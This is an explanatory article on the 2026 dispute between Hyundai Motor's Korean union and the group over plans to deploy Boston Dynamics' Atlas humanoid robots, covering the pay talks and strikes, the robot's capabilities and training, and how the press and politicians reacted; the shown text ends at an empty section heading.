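# The Hyundai Motor union's dispute over Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robots

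## Hyundai Motor, its Korean union and the yearly pay talks

In January 2026, Hyundai Motor's Korean union wrote in an internal letter that no new robot would enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan, sees threat to jobs* (2026). The union was responding to a plan by Hyundai Motor's corporate group to put the humanoid robot Atlas to work from 2028, first at a car factory in the US state of Georgia. Atlas comes from Boston Dynamics, an American company in the same group. The union feared for jobs and raised the matter in that year's pay talks. The talks, which also covered bonuses and retirement, led to strikes in July and August, and members ratified a settlement on 31 August 2026.

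### The carmaker, the group and the robot company

Hyundai Motor has its headquarters in Seoul but builds most of its Korean-made cars in Ulsan, a port city in the south-east. It built its first plant there in 1968 and puts the site's capacity today at more than 1.5 million cars a year. The company describes the site as five car plants, an engine and transmission works, and an export dock. According to AutoGuide's *Inside The Largest Automobile Plant In The World*, 31,000 people work there and the lines can produce 4,500 vehicles a day. The site built 1.52 million vehicles in 2024, about a fifth of the group's worldwide sales. Of the two smaller Korean sites, Asan makes passenger cars for export and Jeonju makes commercial vehicles. Fortune's July 2026 profile, *Hyundai Motor*, lists revenue of $131 billion and profit of $6.6 billion for the company's last fiscal year.

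Hyundai Motor belongs to Hyundai Motor Group, which also includes Kia and businesses in steel, construction, logistics and finance. Executive Chair Chung Euisun runs the group, which employs about 250,000 people. The robot plan is the group's, but the union bargains only with Hyundai Motor.

The group bought control of Boston Dynamics from SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, in a deal that closed on 21 June 2021, according to SoftBank Group's *Hyundai Motor Group Completes Acquisition of Boston Dynamics from SoftBank* (2021). The deal valued the robot maker at $1.1 billion and left SoftBank with 20 percent, Just Auto reported. After several capital increases, SoftBank's share was below 10 percent, and it exercised a put option, a contractual right to make the other owners buy its shares. On 16 July 2026 Hyundai Motor Group (2026) announced that its shareholders were "pursuing" all of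 SoftBank's stake, subject to approvals. The reporters Yang and Kim, in *Hyundai Motor Group to own Boston Dynamics in full*, described this as a move to make the company a wholly owned subsidiary. Three days later, *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect* (Lee, 2026) gave the following planned changes in shareholdings.

| Owner | Before the purchase | After completion |
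|---|---|---|
| HMG Global, a holding company of the group | 56.4% | 62.5% |
| Chung Euisun, personally | 22.6% | 25% |
| Hyundai Glovis, the group's logistics company | 11.25% | 12.5% |
| SoftBank | 9.65% | none |

So "full ownership by the group" includes a quarter share for its chair, and Hyundai Motor, which negotiates with the union, holds no shares directly. Lee put the market's valuation of Boston Dynamics at around 30 trillion won (about $20 billion), with forecasts above 100 trillion won after a stock-market listing. Investors expect the listing around 2028, when Atlas is due to start work. These valuations are uncertain. Chung was to pay 120 billion won for about another 2.4 percent, which implies only about 5 trillion won for the whole firm. Still, the prospect of a listing gives the group a reason besides labour costs to get Atlas into its factories on schedule.

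### The union

The union is formally the Hyundai Motor branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union, an industry-wide federation that issues guidelines for pay demands. In 2025, the branch took its base pay figure from the federation's guideline, according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor Union Demands '30% of Net Profit as Performance Bonus'* (2025). Lee Jong-cheol headed the branch during the 2026 talks.

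The union had 39,638 members when they voted on the settlement in August 2026, according to Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). It had 48,534 at the 2021 settlement, Changhwan Lee reported for Asia Economy. Membership therefore fell 18 percent in five years, before Hyundai used any humanoid robots on its production lines. Retirement probably explains much of the fall. Workers retire at 60, and although the company rehires some of them on one-year contracts, they were not union members in 2025, which the union wanted to change. The union has also demanded regular hiring to replace workers who retire or leave.

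The talks also exclude subcontractors' employees, even those who work in Hyundai's own plants. In 2026 the union asked the company to bargain over their conditions too. Hyundai refused, saying they were not a party to the talks, Herald Economy reported. At the time, a state labour commission was considering the same question under the Yellow Envelope Act, a change to Korea's trade-union law that took effect in March.

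### How a round of bargaining runs

Each round of talks begins with a meeting of union delegates to decide the demands. The union then sends its list to the company, and the two sides begin a series of numbered sessions. In 2026 the delegates met on 16 April. Their top demands were for an extra 149,600 won a month in base pay and a performance bonus of 30 percent of the previous year's net profit, or about 3.1 trillion won, according to Asia Economy's *Hyundai Motor Union Demands Even Larger Performance Bonus Than Samsung Union* (2026).

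The talks can get very detailed. The eighth session of 2026 covered AI and job security, subcontractors, pay for rehired retirees, promotion leave, and commuter bus fares, half of which union members pay under a 1995 agreement. At the session, Hyundai Motor's chief executive, Choi Young-il, described falling sales and a poor second quarter. Lee Jong-cheol complained about perfunctory negotiations.

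During the talks, the union asks management for a single offer covering its whole list of demands, and if no offer comes, it declares that the talks have broken down. Talks can continue after this declaration. In 2025 it came at the seventeenth session, on 13 August, and Asia Economy's *Hyundai Motor Union Declares Breakdown in Wage Talks* interpreted it as a way to get a first offer out of management. In 2026 it came earlier, at the eleventh session, on 12 June. Choi (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor Company labor union declares breakdown in this year's wage negotiations* that Lee Jong-cheol argued the missing offer proved management had no will to negotiate, but kept lower-level talks open.

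After talks break down, the union must apply for mediation to the National Labor Relations Commission, a state body, before it can legally strike. The commission must then find the two sides too far apart and suspend mediation, and more than half of all union members must vote for a strike. In 2026 the union applied on 15 June. The commission held meetings on 19 and 25 June and suspended mediation at the second, finding the gap too wide even to propose a settlement, according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor Company Faces Second Failed Mediation, Strike Looms* (2026). Members had voted for a strike on 24 June, so the union could legally strike from 25 June. It still had to decide whether and when to do so, and the commission offered to mediate again if both sides asked.

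Once negotiators reach a tentative agreement, the members vote on it. Approval requires a majority of the votes cast, while a strike requires a majority of the whole membership. In August 2026, 19,183 members voted yes, which was 61.55 percent of those who took part but slightly less than half of the whole membership.

### Pay every year, the contract less often

Hyundai Motor and its union negotiate pay every year. Less often, they also renegotiate their collective agreement, the standing contract that covers working conditions, job security and procedures. In 2025 they negotiated both, and the union's delegates drafted changes to the agreement along with the pay demands. In 2026 only pay was due for negotiation.

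Press reports blur this distinction, and some describe the 2026 round as "wage and collective bargaining" too. The August deal is better evidence of what the round covered. In it, the two sides left the dispute over the regular bonus to "next year's collective bargaining", according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days* (2026), so the contract should next come up for negotiation in 2027. Earlier rounds also fit a two-year pattern. The 2021 round covered wages and the contract, while Choi's *Hyundai Motor Labor and Management Conclude Wage Negotiations Without Strikes* described the 2022 round as wage negotiations.

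The union can still raise other subjects in a wage year by adding what it calls separate demands. In 2026 these included new hiring, a later retirement age and "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI". Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, reported that the AI demand was new and became a major obstacle in talks that had usually focused on compensation.

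The union can raise a subject through a separate demand, but such a demand is easy to trade away or postpone when the parties mainly need to settle pay. The regular bonus is an example. In 2025 the union sought to raise it from 750 to 900 percent of the ordinary wage by revising the contract. In 2026 it asked for 800 percent in the wage talks, struck for weeks, and obtained a promise to discuss the bonus in 2027. A demand about robots faced the same difficulty. A right of prior consent, which would let the union block a new technology by refusing to agree to it, would normally belong in the collective agreement, which already has a clause on new technology. The next regular chance to revise that clause was a year away.

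### What an hour on strike costs

Hyundai's Korean production lines run in two shifts, morning and afternoon. In a partial strike, the union stops work for part of each shift. In a four-hour strike, for example, the morning shift leaves four hours early and the afternoon shift also works four hours less. Each striker loses four hours of pay, but the line stops for eight hours. A full-day strike of eight hours per shift stops the line for sixteen hours.

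This is why reports of the hours lost in the same strikes can differ by a factor of two. In July and August 2026 each member struck for 60 hours, and the lines lost 120. Financial News put the lost output at 54,000 vehicles and Herald Economy at 55,200, or 450 and 460 vehicles for each hour the lines were stopped. Herald Economy also cited an industry estimate of at least 2.3 trillion won in lost sales. Such estimates probably overstate the lasting damage, because they multiply lost hours by normal output, and a carmaker can build some of the missing cars later. But the stoppages also spread to parts suppliers, which had no vote on the strikes and took no part in the talks.

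Strikers also lose wages, under the rule of no work, no pay, and may lose severance pay too. Money Today's *Wages Drop by 1.92 Million Won, Severance Pay by 14.01 Million Won* (2026) gives both losses in its headline. The severance loss is larger because a Korean employer owes roughly a month's average wage for each year of service, and calculates that average from the last three months before the worker leaves. Losing 1.92 million won over those months lowers the average by 640,000 won a month, which reduces severance by about 14 million won for someone with 22 years' service. A strike can therefore cost a worker about to retire far more than a younger colleague.

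### The 2025 round

Before 2025, the company and the union had settled six years in a row without a strike. In 2025 the union asked for a four-and-a-half-day working week without a pay cut and a retirement age of up to 64, as well as its usual share of net profit. The company also faced new American tariffs. After talks broke down in August, the union held three partial strikes in early September, its first in seven years. Lee later said they lasted 16 hours and cost the company about 400 billion won, but didn't specify whether the 16 hours were the time each member was on strike or the time the production line was stopped. The 2026 strikes were either nearly four times or seven and a half times as long, depending on which measure Lee used.

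On 9 September the negotiators reached a tentative agreement at their twenty-first session. It raised base pay by 100,000 won a month and gave each worker 30 shares and a bonus of 450 percent of monthly pay plus 15.8 million won. The retirement age stayed at 60. Only 53 percent of the 36,208 members who voted approved the deal, The Korea Times (2025) reported.

On technology, the two sides agreed to train software specialists and to promote production of key parts for next-generation powertrains at Hyundai's Korean plants, partly to keep jobs secure as cars come to depend more on software. They also set up a joint task force on working hours and the wage system. Robots do not appear among the main terms in Asia Economy's *Base Pay Raised by 100,000 Won, Performance and Incentive Bonus of 450%*. Hyundai Motor Group unveiled the production version of Atlas less than four months after union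 members approved the deal.

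## What Hyundai plans to do with Atlas

### The announcement of 5 January 2026

Hyundai Motor Group presented its robot plan on 5 January 2026 at CES, a technology trade fair in Las Vegas. Boston Dynamics brought two versions of Atlas: a research prototype, which performed live on stage, and the production version, which the company said it would start building at once in Boston. It had already committed all of that year's robots to a training center that the group was preparing in Georgia and to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, whose AI models it wants to build into Atlas (Boston Dynamics, 2026). It planned to add other customers in early 2027.

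Hyundai Motor Group (2026) announced that Atlas would start in 2028 with parts sequencing and similar processes, and move on to assembling components by 2030. Later, it would do other work involving repetitive motions or heavy loads. The group would validate the robot process by process and, as validation succeeded, extend its use "across entire production sites". Human workers would train and oversee the robots. As part of a $26 billion investment in the United States, the group planned a factory there able to make 30,000 robots a year. It also planned a subscription service for outside customers.

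So the group named one first task, two years away, but its stated ambition already covered whole factories.

### 30,000 robots a year and 25,000 robots in all

The group wants to be able to build 30,000 robots a year in the United States by 2028. It also plans to put a total of more than 25,000 Atlas robots into Hyundai and Kia plants over several years. Press reports often confuse the two figures.

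The group gave the second figure on 18 May 2026, at an investor event in Boston. Until then it had spoken only of "tens of thousands". Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants* explained that having the group's own plants buy the first robots removes the uncertainty of finding early customers and lowers the cost of each machine.

The Investor calculated that deploying 25,000 robots would take up about 83 percent of the factory's annual capacity of 30,000, but this compares a total for several years with one year's output. At full capacity, the factory could build 25,000 robots in ten months, but the group has not said that it will install them that fast. In September, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026) gave the period as "the next few years". A headline in October had all 25,000 on production lines by 2028,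 but the article under it, *공장 안에선 아틀라스, 도로 위에서는 자율주행 AI* (설, 2026), said they would be placed in stages.

Hyundai has given two dates for its goal of making 30,000 Atlas robots a year, so the timing is unclear. In January the group said 2028. In April its chair, Chung Euisun, spoke of producing up to 30,000 a year by 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *Euisun Chung*. Both dates could be right if the factory opens in 2028 and takes two years to reach full output.

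The location of the robot factory is also undecided. Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) placed production at the Metaplant, the group's car factory near Savannah, Georgia. But WardsAuto reported that José Muñoz, Hyundai Motor's president, told investors on 26 August that the site was not final. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) reported on 1 October that the group had already built the factory. This was almost certainly a mistake, since a company official had said nine days earlier that it was still being planned.

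Muñoz also said that customers had guaranteed orders for the first 25,000 robots. The group plans to use the same number in its own plants, so these customers are probably Hyundai and Kia. The guarantee is therefore weak evidence of demand from anyone else.

The group's plans are more definite for actuators, the motor units that drive a robot's joints and make up about 60 percent of a humanoid's cost. Hyundai Mobis, the group's parts maker, is to run an American plant making 350,000 actuators a year from 2028. Divided among 30,000 robots, that is almost 12 each, close to the press estimates of ten or a little more. But Atlas can move in 56 independent ways, so these estimates probably count only the large joints, not the small drives in the hands.

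### The schedule by task

The group has not changed the dates for the tasks since January. It repeated them in a July statement, according to *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Later announcements added the number of robots and a second American plant.

| Date | Place | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Application center at the Metaplant | Training and testing |
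| 2027 | Larger building on the same site | More training, while suppliers prepare to mass-produce the main parts |
| 2028 | Metaplant | Parts sequencing |
| Second half of 2029 | Kia's plant in Georgia | Not announced |
| By 2030 | Metaplant | Assembly of components |
| By 2030, as an aim | Other plants around the world | Not announced |

권 (2026) gives the date for suppliers in *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다*. Boston Dynamics (2026) stated the aim of "further global expansion by 2030" in a release published four days after the CES presentation.

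Parts sequencing means taking parts from storage shelves and putting them into a rack in the order in which the cars will arrive. It is needed because a modern line builds different versions of a car one after another. One car may need a black roof rack, the next a silver one and the third none. This is a sensible first job for a robot because the work usually takes place beside the line, so a robot that pauses or drops something does not immediately stop production, and a barcode can confirm that it has picked the right part.

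Assembly is harder because the robot has to align a part with the car or another part, press or turn it with the right force, and detect when it has not gone in properly. It may also have to do this within the fixed time the line allows for each car.

### What the machine can do

Atlas is 1.9 metres tall and weighs 90 kilograms, according to Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026). Its joints allow 56 independent movements, or degrees of freedom. Most of the joints can turn all the way round, so the robot can move in ways a human cannot, such as swinging its upper body round to a shelf behind it. Its hands are about the size of human hands and have touch sensors in the fingers and palms, so they can grip parts, boxes and handles designed for people.

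The main commercial argument for a humanoid is that a carmaker can put it at an existing workstation instead of rebuilding the station around a machine. Most industrial robots stay in one place, often behind a fence. Atlas walks, and Boston Dynamics intends its all-round cameras and system for detecting people to replace the fence. The robot also connects to the software that runs production and warehouses, so it could receive instructions about which part the next car needs.

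Boston Dynamics says Atlas has a reach of 2.3 metres, which IT之家 took to mean its arm span. Either way, Atlas should be able to reach the upper shelves of an ordinary parts rack.

According to its spec sheet, Atlas can lift 50 kilograms for a moment, carry 30 kilograms for longer, and hold 20 kilograms in one hand. For a job that lasts a whole shift, the 30-kilogram limit matters more than the 50-kilogram figure that headlines tend to use. Thirty kilograms is enough for a typical car wheel with its tyre, but not for a large battery pack or an engine.

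Battery life is not much of an obstacle to running Atlas through two eight-hour shifts. A battery lasts four hours, or two if the robot does heavy lifting. When it runs low, Atlas walks to a charging station and swaps the battery itself in three minutes. Over both shifts, that means three swaps for light work and seven for heavy work, or about 10 to 20 minutes in all, plus the walking. An empty battery recharges in an hour and a half, before the other one runs out, so two batteries per robot are enough for continuous work. Repairs might be an obstacle, but Boston Dynamics promises modular parts that the customer can replace on site.

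The robot can also work at temperatures from -20 to 40 degrees Celsius and withstands water and dust. These features matter more in loading areas and in the other industries Boston Dynamics wants to sell to than on an assembly line.

### How Atlas learns a job

Atlas trains at the Robot Metaplant Application Center, on the grounds of the Metaplant. The center began pilot operation in June 2026 and full operation on 22 September. Its car bodies, parts shelves and workbenches are laid out as they would be in a real plant. Lee reported that Atlas is learning to prepare materials for delivery to the line and to sort parts into assembly order.

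Training begins with a person controlling the robot remotely and taking it through the job. Trainers use virtual-reality headsets and motion-capture suits that record how the wearer moves, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. Each session gives the engineers an example of the robot itself doing the task correctly.

Demonstrations are slow to collect, so Boston Dynamics combines them with practice in simulation, according to its *Atlas evolution from research robot to industrial humanoid*. In simulation it uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damaging anything.

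The engineers use such data to train an AI model that controls the robot. In August 2025 Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute showed Atlas using what they call a Large Behavior Model to carry out a long series of tasks that combined walking with handling objects. Programmers would once have had to code each of these skills by hand, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *AI-Powered Robot by Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute Takes a Key Step* (2025). Google DeepMind's models are supposed to improve the robot's reasoning about its surroundings.

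Atlas then repeats the task in the mock factory while researchers watch its movements and check its performance. Once one robot has mastered the task, Boston Dynamics can copy the skill to all the others, whereas a company has to teach each new worker individually.

The last step will start when Atlas enters real production. Hyundai Motor Group's *CES 2026* describes a loop in which the factories send data back to the center, engineers retrain the robots on it, and the improved robots return to work. Boston Dynamics expects robots to improve with more data, as language models did, and says Atlas needs experience outside the laboratory. The group also plans to expand the center about tenfold. Muñoz said in August that this would happen by the end of 2026, but reports from September and October give 2027.

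Hyundai says people can teach Atlas most tasks in under a day, but training for its first factory job began in June 2026 and will last at least a year and a half. The longer period is the more useful guide for a factory. Atlas may learn the basic movements in a day but need the rest of the time to become dependable with every part and on every shift.

### Evidence of speed and reliability

Boston Dynamics says Atlas works at a "consistent, reliable pace", but neither its launch announcement nor its spec sheet gives a number of parts per hour, an error rate or an average time between breakdowns. The company also tells customers to expect most investments to pay off within two years, an estimate that has to assume a working speed the company has not published.

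The most relevant test took place at the Metaplant in the fall of 2025, before the production version existed. The Robot Report wrote that the American television programme *60 Minutes* filmed an earlier Atlas as it practised sorting roof racks without human help. Zack Jackowski, who ran the Atlas programme, called the test the robot's first real work outside the laboratory. It showed that Atlas could do a form of parts sequencing on its own, but the robot's speed and failure rate were not reported.

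The evidence since then is mostly the companies' own videos. In May 2026 Boston Dynamics showed Atlas moving a 23-kilogram refrigerator onto a table. A documentary it made with Hyundai and Bloomberg Media Studios, released on 30 September, shows the robot lifting a wheel and tyre, carrying parts, and working around a car next to a second Atlas. These films are good evidence of the robot's strength and balance but poor evidence that it can work independently, because remote control is one of its normal operating modes and viewers cannot always tell when it is being used.

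The missing numbers matter because a success rate that sounds excellent in a demonstration could still require a person to stand nearby. If a line builds 60 cars an hour and Atlas supplies one part for each, getting 99 percent of them right still means a mistake about every 100 minutes, and someone has to catch each one before the part reaches the car.

### The planned test in semiconductor factories

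On 17 November 2026, Boston Dynamics announced a trial with GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer and the first customer to test Atlas outside the car industry. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reports that testing will begin early in 2027, although a photo caption in the article describes it as already under way. The companies have not disclosed the tasks or the number of robots, according to IT之家's *波士顿动力人形机器人首次进入半导体制造领域，Atlas明年在格罗方德工厂测试* (2026).

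The two companies first want to find out which jobs a humanoid could do in a chip plant and what performance and safety it would need. They will also do some early training on particular tasks. Chip plants have strict cleanliness and safety rules, and their equipment and pipes leave little room. 최 (2026), in *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스…글로벌파운드리 반도체 팹 투입*, therefore expected the trial's outcome to depend on whether Atlas can move and work there reliably.

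The reliability figure in the announcement, a 99 percent mission success rate, is for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged inspection robot. Since April, two Spots had walked about 900 kilometres through the service level of a GlobalFoundries plant in Singapore and made more than 90,000 inspections. Such inspections involve reading gauges and measuring temperatures rather than picking up parts and putting them in order, so Spot's record is weak evidence of how Atlas would perform in a car factory.

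### No decision for the Korean plants

The group has set no date for Atlas in Korea. On 13 July 2026, during the pay talks, Financial News' *"Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay"* reported that Hyundai had not yet decided whether to bring humanoid robots into its Korean plants. Reports in September and October again described deploying Atlas to plants worldwide, but named none in Korea.

Korean workers still had good reason to think that the plan included them. In describing its CES strategy, Hyundai refers to AI robots at all of the group's manufacturing sites worldwide. The two plants with dates for Atlas are both in Georgia, and the Metaplant employed only about 1,500 people when *60 Minutes* filmed there, so it is hard to see how those two plants could use the planned 25,000 robots. Most would have to go elsewhere, and Ulsan is Hyundai Motor's largest site.

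The group has also promised to invest 125.2 trillion won in Korea over five years from 2026, with AI-powered robotics as the main focus. The money could pay for research, parts production or assembly-line robots. In its January announcement, the group did not commit any of it to using Atlas in a Korean car plant.

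## The union's letter of January 2026

The union responded to the robot plan on 22 January 2026, seventeen days after the presentation in Las Vegas. Reporters used different terms for the document. Yang and Jin, who saw the text for Reuters, called it an internal letter. Cygnus (2026), in *Hyundai Union Flags ‘Employment Shock’ Over Atlas Humanoid Robot Rollout*, called it an internal bulletin, and The Korea Times (2026) called it a statement. Korean reporters called it a *sosikji*, or newsletter, which is the most exact of these terms. The union wrote it for its members. It also posted the warning about robots on its website, according to IANS's *Hyundai Motor union objects to deployment of humanoid robots* (2026).

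*현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동…“노사 합의 없인 1대도 안돼”* (김, 2026) has the longest quotations from the Korean text. In them, the union complained about two company policies, moving production overseas and introducing new technology, by which it meant robots. It called both "one-way traffic" without labour-management agreement and said it would never tolerate them.

### What the union claimed

The union predicted that putting robots into production would cause an "employment shock". The published passages of the letter contain no estimate of how many jobs would be lost or when. Atlas was due to start in 2028 in Georgia, where the union has no members, so the union was probably reacting more to the group's aim of using the robots at all its sites than to the Georgia launch.

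The union also accused Hyundai of wanting to use robots to cut its wage bill and raise profits. It compared the pay of the three workers needed to cover one job around the clock with the upkeep of a robot, and wrote that the difference gave profit-seeking capitalists a good excuse.

The union connected this charge to the stock market. Hyundai Motor's shares rose about 65 percent, from 308,500 won on 6 January to 510,000 won on 23 January, according to *Optimus joins Tesla’s line, but Atlas can’t even cross Hyundai’s plant* (Chea, 2026). The company became the third most valuable on the Korean stock market. The union agreed with the usual explanation for the rise, that investors had begun to value Hyundai as a robot and AI company, but pointed out that the company's main business was still making and selling cars. The Asia Business Daily (2026) reported that the union did not know "whether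 to laugh or cry" about the new ranking.

The union had a point about timing, since investors gained at once from a plan whose first robot would not start work for two years, while workers were left with the risk. But workers got some of the gain too, because the 2025 settlement gave each of them 30 shares. Anyone who had held those shares through the rise was about 6 million won better off on paper. That is little compared with a job that pays 100 million won a year, the average salary the union used in its comparison.

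In the letter's most widely quoted sentence, the union told management to "keep in mind" that not a single robot could enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management. The Reuters translation limits this to robots "using new technology", and IANS's to humanoid robots. The union probably meant a similarly narrow group of robots, since car plants have used welding robots for decades.

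The union did not say in the published passages what it would want in return for its agreement, such as guaranteed jobs for a set number of years. It raised job guarantees later, in the pay talks. Korean law and the existing contract determined whether the union could enforce its condition.

The union's remaining claim was that two Korean plants were short of work because Hyundai had moved production to the Metaplant. It expected the shortage to get worse, because Hyundai planned to expand the Metaplant from fewer than 100,000 vehicles a year to 500,000 by 2028. The union took the expansion as proof that Hyundai meant to move Korean production abroad, while Yang and Jin connected it with American tariffs. In 김's report, the union made its harshest threat over this issue rather than over robots, saying that if management wanted to wreck labour relations, the union would show it how that ends.

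A week later, on 29 January, the union linked the two complaints in a second newsletter. According to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Says 'The World Is Coming Anyway'... Metal Workers' Union Responds*, the union argued that Hyundai would first move production to foreign plants where it could use robots. It predicted that the company would then spread the remaining work among its Korean plants, leave some idle, and eventually fill the gap with new, highly automated factories. This helps explain why the first letter covered both subjects, since keeping robots out of Ulsan would do little for the union's members if Hyundai could build the same cars with robots in Georgia.

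The same day, the union described a project called DF247, a factory in which AI robots would work around the clock. It said the group had discussed the project as a priority at a leadership forum that month. "There is no place for humans anywhere in the plan," the union said, according to The Korea Times' *Lee calls on workers to swiftly adapt to 'unavoidable' AI robotics era* (2026). The project as the union described it went much further than the group's public plan, in which people would train and oversee the robots. The newspaper cited only the union as its source for the project.

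### Agreement first, or no robots at all

The union demanded an agreement first rather than refusing robots outright, so it could still accept them if the company offered enough. Many reports omitted this distinction, most often in their headlines.

김's headline included the union's condition of not even one robot without labour-management agreement. Yoo (2026), in *AI robots to bring 'employment shocks,' Hyundai Motor's South Korea union warns*, put the condition in the first sentence and called the warning the first clear resistance by a major Korean union to the spread of AI. But the headlines of heise online's *Union mobilizes against the use of humanoid robots at Hyundai* and BGR's *Hyundai Union Is Fighting Humanoid Robots Joining The Workforce* (2026) suggested that the union opposed any use of the robots, although the BGR article explained that the union wanted Hyundai to get its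 approval first. Weber (2026), in *Hyundai Union Decries Humanoid Use in Factories*, did not mention the condition and quoted only the union's most hostile sentence, that workers would welcome the plan "under no circumstances".

IANS overstated the union's position in its headline, which had the union objecting to humanoid robots in general. Its first sentence then understated the position, with the union opposing their use "without prior consultation". Consultation is weaker than agreement because a company that has to consult the union must listen to it but can then go ahead anyway.

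Chea cut the condition from the quotation, so the union appeared to have declared that "not a single Atlas robot will be permitted onto the factory floor". Chea did mention the union's objection to a "unilateral push" in the next paragraph.

These reporters had some reason to read the letter as a refusal. If workers would not welcome the robots under any circumstances, they might never agree to them, and a union that can withhold its agreement indefinitely can keep the robots out. But the union had no need to mention an agreement if it wanted to rule the robots out. Its complaint about "one-way traffic" was also about management acting alone.

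### Hyundai's reply and the comparison with Tesla

Hyundai Motor did not immediately comment to Reuters. The Korea Times reported the same day that the company said robots would mainly do repetitive and dangerous tasks that people avoid, and would make labour more efficient. The group had made similar statements since CES. Boston Dynamics (2026) had described "human-centered" robots designed to assist people, and Jang Jaehoon, the group's vice chair, had told reporters on 5 January that robots would also create new kinds of work.

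None of this answered the demand for an agreement. It was also a weak answer to the fear about jobs, because companies pay people to do repetitive work, including parts sequencing, the first task planned for Atlas, where humans now do it.

Later in 2026 the company went a little further and promised to decide on using Atlas at other sites "in dialogue with the employees and workforce representatives" there, HRKatha reported. This meant consulting them, but the company did not say it would accept a refusal.

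Some of the press treated the union as the main problem. Chea called it a "hard-line" union that could stall Hyundai's growth while competitors moved ahead. Tesla, which has no company-wide union, was already testing its humanoid robot Optimus on logistics work at its Texas factory and planned to begin mass-producing the robot that year.

Hyundai Motor Group had chosen 2028 for Atlas's first factory job before the union wrote its letter, so the union was not keeping Atlas out of the factories in January 2026. The union might delay robots in Korea later, but that could not explain Tesla's lead at the time.

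Chea also argued that strong unions in Europe had not seriously obstructed humanoid robots, but Chea's first example was a BMW plant in South Carolina. The second was a Mercedes-Benz trial in Hungary, and a union that accepts a trial may still object to the installation of thousands of robots.

Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, was more conciliatory in an interview with Chea's newspaper, the Korea JoongAng Daily. She said that because Korean unions are strong, it was good to have them "on board" and to make them understand that automation supports their members. She cited Germany, where she said strong unions favour the technology, and added that productivity depends partly on whether staff embrace it. Bieller and the union both wanted the company to involve workers, but she expected this to gain their support, while the union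 wanted a veto.

Kyunghyang Shinmun described hostile comments from readers under Korean news articles. Some called the union "21st-century Luddites", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Others wanted Hyundai to replace all its workers with robots and lower its car prices, and some revived the old insult "aristocratic union".

Readers also blamed the union for a fall in Hyundai's share price that began just after its response. On the day after the letter, the price was still 65 percent higher than on 6 January. Shares that have risen so fast often fall back for other reasons, so the timing is weak evidence that the union caused the fall.

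### The president's remarks and the unions' answer

At a meeting with senior aides on 29 January, President Lee Jae Myung said that a labour union appeared to have announced that it would stop robots from entering production sites. He did not name the union, but The Korea Times reported that many people took him to mean Hyundai's. Lee compared the union's stance to the machine-breaking that followed the introduction of steam engines. He said that nobody could stop the "massive wagon" once it started rolling, so people needed to learn new skills and adapt quickly.

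The president also left out the union's condition. But he doubted that the union really meant to keep robots out and considered its opposition "part of their bargaining strategy", according to The Asia Business Daily's *To Hyundai Motor Union Opposing Robots* (2026). This view was closer to the letter than his comparison with machine-breakers, since a union that is bargaining can accept robots in return for something else.

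He also shared some of the union's fears, warning that the owners of the means of production would become enormously wealthy while most people struggled to find work. He wanted a serious discussion of a "basic society", his term for a country that guarantees everyone a decent minimum standard of living. New skills and a guaranteed minimum would help people cope with the effects of robots, but would not give workers a say in how a company introduces the robots.

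The Korean Metal Workers' Union, the branch's parent federation, answered the same day. It asked whether the state's role was just to leave a rolling cart alone. It said the Hyundai branch had criticised management for bypassing the union and had asked for talks under the collective agreement because it expected Atlas to affect safety, working methods and job security. The federation said critics had distorted this into a "21st-century Luddite movement", The Asia Business Daily reported.

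Yang Kyung-soo, head of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, the national body above the federation, made the same point at a press conference on 5 February. According to 이 (2026), in *민주노총 “현대차 아틀라스, 무조건 반대는 아니다…충분한 숙의 필요”*, he said neither his confederation nor the Hyundai union wanted to block AI or other new technology. But he called it "common sense" that a company should reach an agreement with the union before changing the workplace. He said the two sides should first discuss how robots would affect workers and what the alternatives were.

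Yang also proposed a labour impact assessment, modelled on the environmental assessments that developers carry out before some projects. Such an assessment could have estimated how many jobs were at risk, which the letter did not do. It would not by itself have given the union the power to refuse the robots.

These explanations came from the wider labour movement after much criticism, and their tone was softer than the letter's, which is a reason for some caution. But they did not change the condition, since Yang still insisted on agreement. The federation's account that the union objected to being bypassed also fits the Korean text.

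In April, Park Sang-man, the head of the Metal Workers' Union, told The Korea Times why the fear extended beyond Hyundai's own members. He said that self-driving carts and parcel-handling robots were already moving goods that people used to haul by hand, and that workers in those jobs saw Atlas as the next stage of that change.

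## The Georgia plant and the fear of losing production

Atlas is due to start work in 2028 at Hyundai's Metaplant in Georgia, where the Ulsan union has no members. The union objected because it believes the plant competes with Ulsan for the same cars. Its argument, pieced together from the January newsletters, is that building more cars at the Metaplant would leave Korean lines with less to export to the United States. Robots would then make the American plant cheaper to run, so still more work would go there. Eventually, Hyundai would use the same methods in new, highly automated factories in Korea. By then the union would have fewer members and less work to withhold in a strike.

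Hyundai is moving production to the United States, in some cases directly from Ulsan. But the moves so far have happened without Atlas, and American tariffs explain them better than robots do.

### What the Metaplant builds

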